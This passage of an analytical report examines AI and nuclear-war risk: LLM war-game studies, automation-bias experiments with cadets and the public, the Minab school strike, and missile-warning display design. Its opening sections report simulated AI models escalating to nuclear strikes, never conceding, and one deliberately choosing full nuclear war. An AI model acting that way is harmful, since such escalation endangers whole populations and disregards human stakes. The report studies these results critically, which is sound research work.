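Each model played 14 sides in all, so the bottom row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose lesser steps both times (a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign), but the simulated accidents turned them into all-out war. In these two cases, the closest the study comes to an accidental nuclear war, the models had already escalated so far that one random error was enough to cause it.

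Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that no model ever made a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices. When an opponent used tactical nuclear weapons, models de-escalated only 18 percent of the time. James Johnson, a security researcher, told Jacobs that AI agents could amplify each other's responses, with catastrophic consequences.

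Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior most. Twelve of the games had a set time limit, and a side that was losing when time ran out lost the game. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which might explain part of the effect. Launch under attack is dangerous because it also sets a deadline that makes waiting look like defeat.

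Other models did not predict this change. In one game with a deadline, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2's move that turn ended in full nuclear war. An adviser that mentions the right danger but forecasts something milder could reassure a leader who reads only the forecast.

Press reports made the study sound more alarming than it was. Payne writes that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games. Jacobs gives the same figure for games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. That figure could be correct, but the table shows only that this happened in at least 16 of the 21 games. Jacobs also reports unintended escalation in 86 percent of games as if the models had chosen it, although the program inserted accidents at random.

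### From a game to a warning center

In Payne's games, a model's choices had consequences over many turns, but each pair of models played only six games, spread over different scenarios. Jensen and colleagues found that a single run can't characterize a model, so a second tournament might rank Payne's models differently. The Jensen benchmark has plenty of repetition, but it has no opponent and choices have no consequences.

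Neither study has a group of people who faced the same choices. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but there is no historical set of 21 comparable crises. The closest human comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Jensen and colleagues cite. It found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. That game had no nuclear options, so it can't establish whether people would have used nuclear weapons less often than models.

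The models may also have treated the situation as a game. Each of Payne's contests ended with a winner, and nobody died in the simulated strikes. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, suggested to Jacobs that models may not understand stakes as people do. A model without a leader's fear of destruction would be a poor substitute for that leader in a simulation and a poor adviser in a real crisis.

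The biggest gap is between these tasks and the work of a warning crew, which must decide whether an attack is happening at all from incomplete and sometimes contradictory sensor data. Payne and Jensen and colleagues told their models what was happening and asked what to do about it. They also tested general-purpose models without the instructions, documents and tools that a military would add, and newer versions have since replaced several of those models. Their results are therefore relevant to AI that prepares options for leaders, but provide almost no evidence about AI that sorts satellite detections.

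For that narrower use, the models' instability is better evidence than their escalation rates. The rates depend heavily on the menu of options and the rules, and there is no human comparison to judge them against. Researchers can show that a model gives different answers to the same question without knowing which answer is right.

### Conventional AI threatens nuclear forces

AI could also add to the danger even if no one used it for nuclear decisions. States protect some of their nuclear missiles by moving them around on trucks or hiding them in submarines. An opponent whose AI could combine satellite images, drone video and other data to track all of these missiles might be able to destroy them in a surprise attack. The World Economic Forum (2018) published a warning from RAND that such a system might convince a state that it was about to lose its ability to strike back. That state would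 then look for ways to restore the balance, some of them dangerous.

An invented example shows how quickly the threat grows. Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has the same independent chance, q, of finding and destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is

q²⁰

With q at 50 percent, that chance is about one in a million. At 90 percent it is 12 percent, and at 99 percent it is 82 percent. An attacker who can find most of the launchers still faces near-certain retaliation, but the last improvements in tracking can change that. The defender doesn't know q and has good reason to assume the worst about an opponent's secret AI.

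The war with Iran offers some evidence about how such a hunt works. Singer describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before loitering American drones could find and destroy them, while both sides used AI for tracking and targeting. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, but the hunt went on for months. That suggests AI helps a great deal but does not make a surprise attack on every launcher feasible. Russia and China would be harder to search because they are larger and much better able to shoot down drones.

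A state that fears its missiles could be destroyed can build more, spread them out, or prepare to launch as soon as it sees an attack coming. Preparing to launch is the quickest option, but it makes the state depend more on its warning system. A false alarm that the state could once have waited out then becomes much more dangerous.

The warning system could also come under threat. Lin writes that an opponent might use AI to interfere with nuclear command systems, feed leaders false information, or make nuclear forces easier to destroy. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) also warns of cyberattacks on command systems. Such an attack may not have a nuclear purpose. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack on a conventional air defense network might also disable a radar used for nuclear warning. A state that counts unexplained outages as signs of attack, as Blair said NORAD could in a crisis,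 might mistake the cyberattack for the start of a nuclear strike.

Conventional and nuclear systems are also becoming harder to keep apart. According to Fujimoto and Benz, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces through shared data and AI, includes nuclear command as one of its five lines of effort. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) reports that this overlap is what worries specialists most about AI and nuclear weapons. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Hirsh that, as far as he could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

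Automation could also push a crisis toward nuclear use by shifting the conventional balance, even without threatening nuclear forces. Rethink Priorities points out that if autonomous weapons made one side much stronger, the weaker side might be more tempted to use nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

There are no experiments on this pathway comparable to the war games with language models. The reasoning is plausible and older than modern AI, but it depends on what governments believe about each other's secret capabilities, and those beliefs are hard to study from outside.

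### Is AI the wrong thing to worry about?

Singer believes researchers and governments have spent far too much effort on the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons, and would rather they studied how AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war. He expects AI to raise that risk through an arms race in which falling behind looks permanent, through deception and misjudgment, and through weapons that leave leaders less time to decide.

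His main example of such weapons is the hypersonic glider, which he says could cut the time for a decision to under ten minutes. AI helps these weapons steer, but they would shorten warning times whatever software guided them, so they are not very good evidence about AI, though they are a good reason for arms control.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' psychological blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. One such blind spot is "psychic numbing", the failure of people's concern to grow with the number of victims, which the psychologist Paul Slovic is known for studying. The article's central claim, as Werdmuller (2026) quoted it on Mastodon, is that AI need not launch a weapon or even recommend a strike, because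 "ordinary human fallibility—amplified by machines" may be enough.

Decades of research have documented errors in human judgment. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws on this work to challenge the assumption that leaders will weigh the costs of nuclear war rationally, and warns especially about deceptive comparisons. For example, a limited nuclear strike can look moderate when planners list it next to an all-out one. Software that produces more options more quickly could produce more such comparisons. There is much less evidence that AI makes these errors worse in nuclear decisions. AI might also help by filtering out irrelevant information, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

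Singer agrees with Slovic and Lin more than their titles suggest. All three expect humans to make the decision to use nuclear weapons, and all three worry about misjudgment and haste. None of them thinks the danger depends on superintelligence. Singer also writes that AI is already making humans more likely to start a nuclear war, which is very close to what Slovic and Lin argue.

They differ more over how AI might influence a leader. Singer finds it implausible that leaders would consult an AI about a nuclear strike or follow its advice against their own judgment. He may be right, but the officers who planned to board the Chinese ship trusted an intelligence report and learned only later that the analyst had used a chatbot to produce it. The incident, which CNN revealed three months after Singer's essay appeared, supports his warning about misperception but weakens his assurance that leaders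 would not rely on AI's advice.

Singer and Slovic also favor different remedies. Singer dismisses purely symbolic measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and would prioritize limiting hypersonic weapons, improving defenses and educating leaders about AI. Slovic wants states to reduce the likelihood of nuclear use now while working to abolish the weapons, according to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. Singer has a point about symbolic measures that cover only the launch decision, because a rule that AI must never launch a nuclear weapon would not have stopped the false report about the ship.

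## How do decision aids change the judgement of their users?

The analyst who reported that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components had accepted a chatbot's wrong answer. People also reject a machine's answer when it is right. Changes that prevent one error can cause the other, so it matters which error warning crews are prone to, and under what conditions.

### Two opposite errors

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms: errors of commission, in which users act on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which users fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output in favor of one's own judgment, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

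Kahn and colleagues illustrate aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and misidentified the aircraft themselves.

Aversion to decision aids is the safer error in nuclear warning only when the computer reports an attack. A sceptical crew then won't start a war on that report alone. But software that sorts satellite detections will nearly always report no attack, and a crew that wrongly overrules it creates a false alarm.

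| User's error | Machine reports an attack | Machine reports no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong output (automation bias) | False alarm | Missed attack |
| Rejects a right output (algorithm aversion) | Missed attack | False alarm |

The same person can trust a decision aid too much in one case and too little in another. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research by Chong and colleagues which found that self-confidence strongly influences whether people accept an AI's advice. People who doubt their own ability may keep relying on an AI that performs badly, while very confident people may reject good advice. During a single shift, an officer could therefore accept the software's assessment of an unfamiliar kind of launch and overrule its assessment of a familiar one, without checking its evidence either time.

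### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used a guide to distinguishing features to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten planes whose features were partly or fully hidden, with ten or seven seconds for each.

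After most of these judgments, the participant received a recommendation and could keep or change the first answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds the participant received no recommendation, and the first answer stood.

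Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on what Horowitz and Kahn call AI background, an index of a person's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience using AI. People with the least background switched 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people with a moderate amount and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They infer that beginners are averse to AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge rely on it about as much as they should.

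The numbers don't fully support that reading. A switch isn't necessarily an error, since half the advice was right. The switch rate was 16 percent among people with the most AI background and 20 percent among those with the least, so if the higher rate is a sign of aversion, it is hard to see why the lower one is a sign of good judgment. Few people were at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The study is better evidence that reliance on AI varies with background than that experts rely on it the right amount.

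Other influences were smaller. Participants switched to the AI's answer 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds, and 1.7 points more often when the AI was described as extensively tested. They switched about one point less often for each practice round they had answered correctly, which fits the idea that confident people take less advice.

### What changed when the participants were cadets

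In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice themselves. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate the problem because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it, adjusted for differences such as age and sex, was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

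| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched when the source was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Switched when the source was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how reliable the source was said to be. They switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested source as for an untested one, while the described level of testing made almost no difference to the public. Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more worried about its dangers, and less likely to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

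This is encouraging, but the cadets followed wrong advice in only 20 trials, so the estimate is imprecise (the 95 percent interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent). The public also did barely better than chance during practice, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even if it is sometimes wrong. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference, though the two groups took the test three years apart and may differ in ways that nobody measured.

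Their result on algorithm aversion is harder to accept. They report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice. But they counted 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. That total would include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

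If so, true rejections can't be that common. The advice was correct in about 50 of every 100 trials. Even if participants had guessed at random, they would have been wrong at first in only 25 of those, so at most 25 in 100 trials could be rejections of correct advice. If cadets did as well as they had in practice, the limit would be about 12. The 44 percent probably consists mostly of people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

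It also tested only errors of commission. Every participant who could change an answer had received the machine's advice, so nobody could have overlooked a problem for lack of it.

### Officers and strike recommendations

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a task closer to real military work, testing a detailed replica of an AI system that recommends targets in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and made participants evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

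A plane in the West Point test was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count errors. Approving a strike that may kill civilians is partly a moral decision, and an officer who hesitates may be right. The Israeli result shows that military personnel don't automatically approve what an AI recommends, but it doesn't show that their reluctance was a mistake.

It also isn't clear that people behave this way in a war. The study, as quoted in a comment on Schneier's blog, mentions reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some recommendations from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong about how operators used Lavender, and that the system's results reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. Participants in an experiment may also be more careful because they know researchers are watching.

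Explanations could also have drawbacks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that take a lot of mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. If an explanation makes officers more willing to accept recommendations, it helps when the AI is right but also makes them more likely to accept its errors.

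The evidence on more senior officers is about their attitudes. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. In a conjoint experiment, the officers judged invented systems that differed in several features, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. These results can help predict which systems officers would want, but not whether they would notice when a system was wrong. None of these experiments tested intelligence analysts or missile warning crews.

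### A simulated nuclear crisis

The European Leadership Network, a group of current, former and future European leaders, ran a workshop that came closer to nuclear decisions by having groups work through a simulated nuclear crisis (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*). The participants included former military advisers, strategic analysts, behavioral scientists and technology developers from Europe, North America and Australia.

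They used an early prototype of a "digital twin", a computer model of the setting in which leaders would make decisions during a crisis. Each group went through the same crisis three times:

1. In the first round there was no disruptive technology. Participants had intelligence updates, diplomatic options and their own discussions, with limited time and incomplete information.
2. The second round added misinformation generated by AI, deepfakes and cyber disruptions, which made the situation more ambiguous and coordination harder.
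3. The third round kept these disruptions and added warnings about bias. Before the group discussed a decision, the program flagged points at which bias might enter. It did not recommend what to do.

Afterward, the participants compared the rounds and discussed where bias had appeared. The main finding was that they trusted AI selectively. When its output matched a group's expectations, the group took it as confirmation. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one participant said. When the output contradicted the group's assumptions, participants were more likely to set it aside than to look into it. Few groups described moments when someone would stop to ask what the AI assumed, what data it lacked, or how they could detect an error in its reasoning.

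Pogrebna and Paul interpret this as automation bias and algorithm aversion in the same people. An example with invented numbers shows how such selective trust can sacrifice accuracy. Suppose an officer answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a machine answers 90 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. In 100 questions they disagree on 26, and the machine is right about 18 of those. An officer who always follows the machine will be right 90 times. An officer who accepts the machine's answer only when it matches their own will be right 80 times, the same as without the machine, but will feel more certain in the 74 cases where the two agree. Some of that extra certainty is justified, but less of it is if the machine drew on an intelligence report that the officer had already read.

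Participants also worried that graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made the AI's output look more credible even when its reasoning was unclear, and that leaders might take more risks if the estimated chance of conflict was low. The people who spoke most confidently tended to lead the groups, and once a group had begun to agree, objecting felt socially risky. Participants also thought that leaders would worry more about failing to respond to a real threat than about overreacting to a false one, which would push them toward acting "just in case".

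These findings are participants' reflections, not measured outcomes. Pogrebna and Paul don't report how many people took part, what the groups decided in each round, or how often they accepted the AI's advice. Many comments are about what real leaders might do. The organizers had invited participants to look for bias, so it is less surprising that they found it.

Pogrebna and Paul do not report whether the warnings changed any decision, and the workshop's design would have made their effect hard to measure. Every group saw the warnings in the third round, after working through the same crisis twice, so practice could have explained any improvement in their decisions. The workshop is useful mainly because it suggests a pattern, selective trust, that an experiment could test by randomly varying whether the AI advice people see agrees with them.

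### The Patriot shootdowns and the Minab school

Real accidents can show whether experimental findings hold when lives are at stake, although their causes are harder to isolate. In 2003, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. If an organization tells its crews to trust a machine more than they should, an operator who follows the rules can make the same mistake as one with automation bias, and training individual operators to be more sceptical would not change those rules.

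On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images had shown the change for years. One analyst noticed it as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to that database. The military then put the site into Maven, Palantir software that uses AI to combine more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. Staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had taken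 hours in earlier conflicts.

According to the officials, some staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. If their account is right, these staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of an alert as a sign that the information was sound. The cadets' experiment could not test for this kind of error.

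Palantir disputes that its software was at fault and says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. A person familiar with the matter said that the company later added a feature that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies, and that the feature has already caught some. This suggests that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

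The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no available reporting shows that an AI decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, has said that people make the final decision about what to hit. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) say the AI systems mostly worked as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

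Other causes had little to do with AI. The Pentagon had cut the regional command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. An old database entry can also mislead people who don't use AI. The best-supported conclusion is that Maven sped up the use of a false record, and that some staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform.

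An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how decision aids affect people's responses from how they affect the number and speed of attacks. Even if Maven did not affect anyone's judgment, a force that strikes ten times as many targets with the same error rate makes ten times as many errors. Agahi treats Minab as a cautionary example for using AI in nuclear early warning without verifying the intelligence behind its assessments. The comparison is reasonable for the risk of relying on a record that nobody rechecks. It is weaker for the risk from a larger number of attacks, because a president would face one decision about launching, not a thousand.

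### Do training, delay or judging first reduce the errors?

Kahn and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have proved, that West Point's training helps explain why cadets followed bad advice less often. Cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to match their confidence in an AI to its tested accuracy. However, when the researchers considered several factors together, a participant's AI background did not predict automation bias, while being a cadet did. The academy's selection of students or its general military training may therefore explain the difference, rather than what cadets knew about AI.

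An hour's introduction to AI could even move a crew member from suspicion to overconfidence. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with a moderate AI background accepted the AI's answer more often than people with almost none. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't confirm that individuals change this way as they learn.

Training also has to address the automation bias that reliable software can encourage. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reports that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A missile warning program might be right thousands of times in a row, which would give its users little practice at catching its mistakes. Exercises could provide that practice by sometimes giving crews wrong output that they have the means to detect.

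Delay should help if people use the time to look at evidence that the machine did not use. Officials had time to reexamine the report about the Chinese ship, whereas the order to hit more than 1,000 Iranian targets within a day left less time for checks. But the experiments did not isolate the effect of time. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, deadlines were shorter and planes were also harder to identify, so either could explain why more people switched. Waiting without new evidence may only give a group longer to become attached to its first interpretation, as participants in the simulated nuclear crisis feared.

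Procedures could instead require a crew to record its own judgment before seeing the machine's. In both Horowitz and Kahn's study and the West Point study, everyone who received advice had to answer first, so neither can show whether this order is better than the reverse. They do show that answering first doesn't eliminate automation bias, since members of the public still followed the AI in about 18 percent of the trials in which it was wrong.

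*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measured how far people move after judging first. Participants in this experiment, which was not military, made a numerical forecast, saw advice and then gave a final forecast. A simple formula describes the result:

final forecast = (1 − w) × first forecast + w × advice

where w is the weight a person gives to the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring it, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. The estimated weight was 0.65 for an AI presented as the organization's own and 0.55 for a personal AI. When participants saw both, they gave the two AIs a combined weight of 0.65, leaving 0.35 for their own first forecast.

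If a warning officer gave advice similar weight, a first estimate of a 10 percent chance of attack would rise to between 54 and 62 percent after software showed 90 percent. That would be an improvement if the software was right, and forecasts in the experiment did become more accurate on average. But the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the weight given to the personal AI's advice runs from 0.36 to 0.70, and averaging over participants instead gives a weight of 0.41. The same method gives 0.44 for advice from a human expert, so people did not seem to treat the AI very differently.

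Judging first could also increase algorithm aversion, because people may defend an answer they have already given. Changing the order in which a crew sees information may therefore reduce one error but increase the other. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people either to judge before seeing the AI's answer or to see it from the start.

Recording an officer's judgment before the officer sees the software's answer is useful even if it does not make the final judgment more accurate. An officer who has seen the answer can't give an independent opinion on it, so if the officer agrees, a commander may count one piece of evidence twice. The earlier record lets the commander see whether the officer's judgment and the software's answer matched independently, and a display of disagreement could show both.

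Judging a single event before seeing the software's result would probably take little time, since participants in the airplane tests had at most ten seconds to give their first answer. But Space Force crews track thousands of potential missile events a month, and judging every one this way would bring back much of the work that the software is supposed to save. A rule that applied only to events serious enough to start a conference call would add much less work and would preserve an independent human judgment for the cases that might reach a president.

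## What should a display show when the evidence conflicts?

Recording an officer's judgment before the officer sees the software's answer achieves little if the software then averages the two. Suppose two people estimate the chance that an attack is under way. The average is 50 percent if one estimates 90 and the other 10, and also if both estimate 50. A commander who sees only the average can't tell which situation it is, but the two call for different actions. In the first, one person probably has evidence or an assumption that the other lacks, and a short conversation might move the answer close to 90 or close to 10. In the second, both find the evidence inconclusive, so only new evidence is likely to help.

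A display designed to show disagreement would keep conflicting evidence separate. There appears to be no public standard for such a display in missile warning, so its requirements have to come from rules for written intelligence, general proposals about military AI, and inference from past alarms.

### The Iraq estimate and the rules that followed

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies included several dissents in a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Energy Department specialists thought some aluminum tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical or biological agents.

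The government released a public version the same month. It did not name the dissenting agencies, noted only that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, and left out the State Department's broader objection. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no active nuclear weapons program.

The classified text was one of several estimates from those years in which analysts stated how confident they were without defining their terms, according to a research note from the National Intelligence University. Partly in response, Congress required in 2004 that reviewers check whether intelligence reports properly express uncertainty.

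The public version of the estimate left out the dissents, but officials with access to the classified version could read them, so the omission can't explain the decision to go to war. The episode is better evidence that summaries leave out disagreement than that leaders heed it when they see it.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, issued common rules for analysis in 2007. ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, usually called ICD 203, tells analysts to assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event could have a large impact. They should state the assumptions on which a judgment depends and what new evidence would change it. They should also bring significant differences between agencies to the attention of the people who use their reports. (These details come from the 2015 text, which ODNI revised in 2023.)

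ICD 203 also assigns probability ranges to words. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts must keep these terms out of any sentence that states their level of confidence, because confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind an estimate rather than the likelihood of the event. A 50 percent estimate from three working sensors deserves more confidence than a 50 percent estimate from one faulty sensor.

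### What the display needs

ODNI wrote these rules for intelligence reports, not for screens that a warning crew reads in minutes. Some of the rules transfer easily to warning displays, but other display requirements have no published model.

The display should show each channel's result before any software combines them, because a fused score can hide a disagreement between sensors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that people who work with AI for medical diagnosis have asked for this kind of separate evidence. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose transparent outputs for military AI in general, because software can narrow the options before anyone reviews them. Applying their proposal to missile warning is an inference. A single channel's result may also include a machine's judgment, because early-warning sensors already use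 simple forms of AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. The display should therefore identify any program that has filtered a channel's data.

A blank entry for a radar needs a label: "searched and found nothing", "cannot see yet" or "out of service". Bayes' rule, written here in terms of odds, shows how much the difference matters:

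new odds = old odds × (chance of no detection if there is an attack ÷ chance of no detection if there is none)

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a satellite alarm during a crisis meant a 49 percent chance of attack. If a working radar had a 95 percent chance of detecting the missiles by now and hasn't done so, the odds shrink about twentyfold and the chance of attack falls to about 5 percent. The chance stays at 49 percent if the missiles would still be below the radar's horizon, or if the radar is broken, unless an attacker might have broken it. A crew that sees the same blank space in all three cases could dismiss a real attack too early or take a broken radar as reassurance. Strategic Command's rule that battlefield warning crews report outages suggests that a display should show a radar's status beside the attack assessment.

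When someone disagrees, the display should give the person's name or role, the reason, and the evidence that would settle the question. Without these details, a commander can only count the people on each side. ICD 203 supports most of this requirement, because it covers contrary information, differences between agencies, and indicators that would change a judgment. For missile warning, the display should go beyond ICD 203 and also give a deadline for the deciding evidence, because evidence that arrives later is useless.

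Copies of the same evidence should not count as agreement. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each concludes that an attack is 90 percent likely. If they used the same evidence, the best combined estimate is still 90 percent. If their evidence was independent, it is about 99 percent:

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.99

People may not notice when several reports rely on the same source. In four experiments in *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019), participants were as confident in a conclusion when the reports supporting it drew on one source as when they drew on independent sources. The result is uncertain, because FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study, also titled *The Illusion of Consensus*, lists only a student project, which did not reproduce the result. Other experiments suggest that people give independent sources more weight when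 researchers make the independence obvious, which is a good reason to mark shared sources. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* already requires a citation wherever a judgment, an alternative view or a level of confidence depends on a source. A display could use such citations to group all the assessments that rely on one satellite.

A display should show a range instead of a single score when nobody knows the exact figure. In the earlier example, the chance that a double alarm was real fell from 90 percent to 8 percent as the share of false alarms with a common cause rose from zero to a tenth. If that share is unknown, the display should show "8 to 90 percent" and explain beside it why the range is so wide. No single term in ICD 203 covers that range, which runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

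How the display presents uncertainty also matters. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing an AI's confidence in its identification of targets on a military map. Users understood the situation better with a printed label than with a colored dot that they had to hover over for details, probably because the label let them see the probabilities without doing anything. The test had few users and compared only those two designs.

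The display should also show how much time is left to decide and when the next evidence is due. If radar data will arrive at minute 11 and the president can wait until minute 25, there is little reason to decide at minute 10. This requirement is an inference, and a countdown may push people to act before it reaches zero. Stating which option is about to expire could reduce that risk, since retaliation by submarine has no such deadline.

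Finally, the system must keep dissents from being dropped in later summaries. Annett and Giordano propose logs of military decisions that auditors can check. These would help investigators afterward, but a president needs to see the dissent during the crisis. The software could attach it to the assessment so that nobody can forward one without the other, even when another program shortens the text. This recommendation is an inference from the Iraq estimate and from the false report about the Chinese ship, in which the standard format hid a chatbot's mistake.

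### One false alarm on two displays

Suppose a satellite detects what look like four missile plumes while tension is rising. The missiles would take 30 minutes to arrive, and sending and carrying out a launch order would take five minutes, so the president has until minute 25 to decide. Two programs that analyze the satellite's data both report missiles. The staff disagree about whether the chance of an attack at any given check is still 1 in 100,000 or has risen to 1 in 1,000. The sensors have the same invented error rates as before, and the alarm is false.

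| Minute | Event | Consensus display | Dissent-visible display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both programs identify four missiles | Attack: 99.9% | Attack: 1 to 49%. Both programs use one satellite. Radar cannot see the missiles until minute 11. |
| 5 | An analyst suspects reflected sunlight | 99.9% | Same range. Analyst objects: the sun, a cloud and the satellite are nearly in line. A radar track by minute 11 would count strongly against this. |
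| 7 | An officer asks about a second satellite | 99.9% | Same range. Second satellite out of service since yesterday, so it counts for neither side. |
| 11 | The radar is working but finds no missiles | 98% | Attack: below 1 to 5%. Radar searched the expected area and found nothing. |
| 12 | Staff prepare a summary for the president | 98% | The range, the radar result and the analyst's objection |

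At minute 2, the consensus display counts one satellite alarm twice. The alarm should multiply the odds of an attack by 950, but the software applies that factor twice because it treats the two programs as independent channels. It also uses the higher prior without showing that it does. When the radar finds nothing, the software correctly reduces the odds about twentyfold, but they were so high that the display still shows 98 percent. A commander who requires 90 percent certainty would consider the attack confirmed.

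A consensus display that didn't double count the evidence could have shown 49 percent at minute 2 and 5 percent at minute 11, and both would have been reasonable. The advantage of the dissent-visible display is that the crew can find the double counting themselves, because they can see that both programs used the same satellite. On the consensus display, they would find it only if they already knew how the software worked.

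If the missiles had been real, the consensus display would have been right from minute 2. The more cautious display would have stayed at 1 to 49 percent until the radar detected the missiles at minute 11, then risen to between 15 and 95 percent, assuming that 5 percent of each channel's false alarms have a common cause. That would still leave 14 minutes to narrow the range and decide, though an attack from a nearby submarine might leave none.

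### What people do when they see disagreement

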